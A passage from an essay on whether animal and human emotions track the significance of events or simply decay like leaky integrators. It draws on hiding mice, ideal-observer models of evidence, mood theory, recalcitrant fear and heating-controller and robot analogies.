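or 61% after one minute, 37% after two and 14% after four. If the mouse's fear matched this probability, it would decay exactly like a leaky integrator with a time constant of two minutes, although nothing would be leaking. The fear would fall because the mouse had less and less reason to think the predator was there.

Suppose the mouse can see outside and watches the predator leave after one minute. The probability that the predator is still there drops to zero at once. The departure doesn't affect a leaky integrator that was filled by the predator's appearance, because the integrator receives no input about it.

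| Minutes since the predator appeared | Probability that it is present, no view outside | Probability that it is present, mouse sees it leave at one minute | Leaky integrator, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |

Silence can also be evidence that the predator has left. If the mouse can listen, and would hear a remaining predator 0.5 times per minute on average, then two minutes of silence reduce the probability that the predator is still there to 24% instead of 37%. The integrator again stays at 0.37.

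The mouse should keep hiding even after the predator has probably gone. If a minute outside with the predator is 100 times as bad for the mouse as a minute of hiding, it should hide until the probability that the predator is still there falls to 1%, which takes 9.2 minutes. If the predator is twice as dangerous, the mouse should hide for another 1.4 minutes. A leaky integrator also adds 1.4 minutes if it starts at a level proportional to the danger and keeps the mouse hidden until it falls to a fixed threshold. The finding that more important events cause longer emotions therefore can't distinguish inference from decay.

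The table suggests that an experimenter could test whether a state tracks significance rather than stimulus strength by changing the information while holding the stimulus fixed. The experimenter could frighten two groups of mice in the same way, let only one learn that the danger is over, and compare how long they hide. But a departing predator is itself a stimulus, and it might reduce the mouse's fear as an opposite error reduces an integral term. To avoid this, the experimenter could use a click that has regularly announced the predator's departure for one group and has meant nothing to the other. Both groups would then experience the same fright and the same click, so if only the first group came out early, the difference would have to lie in what they had learned.

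The imaginary fire controller could pass even this version, because it could learn to lower its alarm level at the sound of a click as easily as to raise it when the kitchen door opened. A stronger test would require the mouse to infer that the danger was over from facts it had never experienced together.

### Leaky integration as an approximation to inference

Slow decay is also more compatible with inference than the test implies, because a leak can roughly allow for change. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, worked out how an ideal observer should decide between two possible sources of a series of noisy signals when the source may switch without warning. The observer should add up all the evidence if the source never switches, but give older evidence less weight if the source may have switched, because that evidence may no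 longer apply.

Their rule is

L(n) = ψ(L(n − 1), H) + LLR(n)

Here L is the observer's belief, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of one source. LLR measures how strongly the latest signal favours that source, and H is the probability that the source switches at each step. The function ψ reduces the previous belief to allow for a switch. When the belief is weak, ψ is close to (1 − 2H) × L, so the observer keeps a fixed fraction of it, as a leaky integrator does. The leak should be faster when the source switches more often.

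When H is 0.1, a leaky integrator that approximates the rule keeps 80% of its level at each step. A weak belief of 0.5 falls to 0.40 in both the leaky integrator and the ideal observer. A strong belief of 5, or odds of about 148 to 1, falls to 4 in the leaky integrator but to 2.14, or about 8.5 to 1, in the ideal observer. Since there is always a 10% chance that the source has just switched, old evidence alone can't justify odds better than 9 to 1. If the next signal has a strength of −3, the ideal observer's belief reverses to −0.86, while the leaky integrator's is still +1 and needs more evidence to reverse. Seeing the predator leave is an extreme case of such a signal.

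People behave more like the ideal observer, at least in the laboratory. In one of Glaze and colleagues' two tasks, a star appeared on a screen and volunteers judged which of two triangles had produced it. The correct triangle switched at a rate that changed between blocks of trials, and nobody told the volunteers the rate. The rates that best explained their choices correlated with the true rates at 0.72, so the volunteers had learned roughly how often the triangle switched in each block. The ideal rule also described their choices better than a leaky integrator did, even one whose leak could differ between blocks.

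*Rats adopt the optimal timescale for evidence integration in a dynamic environment* reports that rats, too, can discount old evidence at a rate that suits a changing world. Some findings of this kind are less informative. *Dissociable encoding of evolving beliefs and momentary belief updates* describes an experiment in which people gave later evidence more weight, which both the ideal rule and a plain leaky integrator predict. The rule and the integrator differ most in how they respond to a signal that contradicts a firm belief.

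These experiments concern perceptual decisions, which need not involve fear, but they suggest a different interpretation of the leaky integrators that fit the behaviour of flies. If hawks usually stay for two minutes, natural selection could have given a fly's internal state a two-minute time constant. The fly would then make a reasonable estimate of the danger without representing hawks or probabilities. Its estimate would be wrong only when it received information that the integrator couldn't use.

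Nettle and Bateson apply similar reasoning to moods. Some researchers model mood as a leaky total of reward errors; Nettle and Bateson treat it as a running estimate of how dangerous or rewarding the surroundings are, which sets how much evidence an animal needs before it responds. If all four outcomes of responding or not responding matter equally, an animal should treat a noise as a predator when the noise is at least

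(1 − p) / p

times as likely to come with a predator as without one. Here p is the probability of a predator before the noise. Suppose p averages 0.5, and half of any deviation from the average carries over to the next day. After a day on which p was 0.9, the animal should expect 0.7, so the threshold is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. It should flee even from a noise that is less than half as likely with a predator as without one. After a quiet day on which p was 0.1, the threshold is 2.33. If nothing carried over from day to day, it would be 1 on both.

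Paul and Mendl also thought persistence useful because dangers cluster in time. In Nettle and Bateson's model, persistence is most useful when the clustering is moderate. If danger today didn't help predict danger tomorrow, the animal should reset its state each day, and if conditions hardly ever changed, it could keep the same state for life.

The estimate can also cover the animal's own condition. A day of attacks leaves an animal tired or hurt, which makes an undetected predator more dangerous. Nettle and Bateson use this to explain why giving captive birds more cover, which should make predators seem less of a threat, changed how the birds responded to signs of poison in their food. The risk from predators is not evidence about poison, so if mood tracked each danger separately, the added cover should not have affected the response to poison. Nettle and Bateson suggest that an animal in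 better condition can cope better with both dangers. Alternatively, mood may be a cruder signal than their theory requires, and may spread from one danger to the other because nothing in the brain keeps them separate.

### Threats an animal has to infer

*Why emotion research is stuck*, a 2026 essay in The Transmitter, argues that neuroscientists should study how animals infer threats and take account of context, instead of concentrating on simple learned and innate responses. Its author, a neuroscientist, recalls feeling anxious when walking past a high school bully's house, although nothing bad had happened there, and much less anxious when seeing him in class with teachers present. The house was a threat only by inference, and the bully was the same stimulus in class as on the street.

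The essay recommends an experiment called sensory preconditioning. An animal first learns that two neutral stimuli, such as a tone and a light, go together. It then learns that the light predicts something unpleasant. If the tone now frightens the animal, the fear can't come from direct experience, because the tone was never paired with the unpleasant event. The author's laboratory found that rodents learn such indirect threats, and that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, linked both the direct and the indirect signal with the unpleasant event.

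This version of the information test can be run on rodents. The tone is physically the same before and after the animal learns about the light, and only its significance has changed. An integrator with fixed inputs fails the test. But a chain of two learned connections, from tone to light and from light to danger, would pass, so passing doesn't require much of a model of the world. The author acknowledges that many experiments can't show when behaviour depends on such a model.

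Like Anderson and Adolphs, the essay leaves aside the question of conscious feeling, but it sets requirements beyond their list. It treats emotion as partly inference about hidden states, such as whether the present surroundings are safe. In this account, a sustained state is useful because it provides context for judging what happens next.

By this standard, much of the animal evidence for persistence is inconclusive. The flies that stayed away from their food after a series of shadows could not know whether the danger had passed, so they would have waited whether they were inferring that a threat remained or their internal state was just slow to decay. In Nair and colleagues' mice, the aggression signal took tens of seconds to decline after the team removed the intruder. If a mouse noticed that the intruder had gone, a signal that tracked his presence should have dropped at once. The signal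 may instead have tracked the chance that he would come back, or it may just have decayed slowly. In Liu and colleagues' female mice, the signal dropped immediately after ejaculation. This looks more like a state that ends when the situation does, but a fixed physiological reset would produce the same drop.

### Fear that survives the facts

Human fear often doesn't match what the frightened person believes. Kurth, in *Emotion*, describes the glass-floored Skywalk over the Grand Canyon, where visitors can see the canyon floor about 4,000 feet below. Some are thrilled and don't want to leave, while others are terrified even though they know the platform is safe and could hold the weight of 71 fully loaded jumbo jets.

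Thrilled and terrified visitors see the same drop and respond to it in opposite ways, which supports the appraisal view's claim that emotion depends on more than the stimulus. But the example counts against the claim that emotion must track the person's judgement. A visitor can be afraid while judging that there is no danger. Philosophers call such an emotion recalcitrant because it conflicts with the person's own considered judgement. If fear had to track that judgement, recalcitrant fear would not be fear, which is absurd.

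An appraisal theorist can reply that people evaluate events in more than one way. A fast, automatic process registers a 4,000-foot drop while the visitor believes, on reflection, that the floor will hold. This is plausible, and it would also explain why someone can be startled by a hose and know within a second that it is harmless. But the reply makes the criterion harder to test. If any fear that doesn't fit the facts is attributed to a hidden appraisal, then every fear tracks an appraisal by definition. The theorist needs to measure the automatic appraisal independently of the fear.

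The Transmitter essay offers another explanation for some such cases. It argues that when fireworks at a local fair frighten someone with post-traumatic stress disorder, the person's internal model has failed to represent the fair as a safe place. The fear would then be a mistaken inference. This explanation fits the fair better than the Skywalk, where visitors know they are safe.

Some of what persists in people does seem to be plain decay. The man who mistook the hose for a snake may still have a pounding heart after he is sure it is a hose. Suppose his fear was 10, half from believing there was a snake and half from bodily arousal that fades with a time constant of 5 minutes. When he recognises the hose, the level drops to 5, and three minutes later it is 2.7. If a neighbour then makes a rude remark that would normally raise his anger to 4, the leftover arousal may bring it to 6.7.

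The psychologist Dolf Zillmann called this effect excitation transfer, in which arousal left over from one event strengthens the emotional response to the next. The idea builds on the work of Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer. According to *Understanding Emotions*, they thought bodily arousal was much the same in every emotion, so people had to use whatever information was available to interpret it. To study how people make sense of arousal they can't readily explain, they gave 185 men injections, which they said were to test a vitamin's effect on eyesight.

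In excitation transfer, leftover arousal behaves like the level in a leaky integrator. It lasts for a while, adds to the next input and carries no record of where it came from. But what the person knows still matters, because the effect depends on them not tracing the arousal to its real source. The man who realises that his heart is still pounding from the hose is less likely to blame his neighbour for it.

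Human responses can also grow with the number of stimuli when their danger stays the same. In the study that gave patients and mice puffs of air to the eye, the sustained response became stronger with each puff, according to Central Florida Public Media's *To get from experience to emotion, the brain hits sustain* (2025). An integrator would produce the same buildup, and the last puff was no more harmful than the first. The response may still track significance, though, because someone who has had five puffs has good reason to expect a sixth.

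These cases make the strict version of the revised criteria untenable. A state that ended at the moment of reassurance, and whose intensity depended only on considered judgement, would be unlike most human fear. A weaker version, which requires only that information make some difference, includes human fear. In the invented example, recognising the hose immediately halved the fear. But there is no obvious reason to require a drop of half rather than a tenth, and a state that dropped by a tenth would be mostly a leaky integrator.

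### A controller that can take in news

Engineers have long built systems that pass the information test. One example is a state estimator, a program that estimates something it can't measure directly by combining measurements with a model of how things usually change. Glaze and colleagues derived the continuous version of their ideal observer from one such estimator, the optimal filter for a signal that jumps between two states.

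The heating controller could estimate the probability that a window is open and supply 5 degrees' worth of extra heat multiplied by that probability. Suppose a sudden fall in temperature raises the probability to 100%, and people in this house close open windows at a rate of 0.5 per hour. If the temperature sensor then fails, so that no more evidence arrives, the probability falls to 37% after two hours, and the extra heat falls in proportion. If someone instead presses a button marked "window shut", both drop to zero immediately.

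The integral controller overheated the room after the window closed. The controller with an estimator avoids this because it can use the information that the draught has stopped.

A heating controller can respond to importance too. If the owners enter that a newborn baby sleeps in the room, the program could double the extra heating for the same draught. The stimulus would be unchanged and the response would be larger because more was at stake. The baby matters to the parents and not to the controller, but ruling out the controller for that reason relies on the requirement that a system have needs of its own, which tracking significance doesn't give it.

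Combining the two requirements excludes the heating controller, but not every machine. The robot that returned to its charger earlier after nearly running out of power already acted to meet a need. Suppose an engineer lets it receive messages about the building. If a message reports that the last near miss happened only because a cleaner had unplugged the charger for an hour, the robot can cancel the extra caution at once. If a message reports that the charger will be unplugged every evening from now on, the robot can become more cautious before anything goes wrong. With a battery gauge, a clock and a few lines of arithmetic, its caution would outlast the near miss, vary in degree, serve a need on which its operation depends, and change with the significance of events while the stimulus stayed the same.
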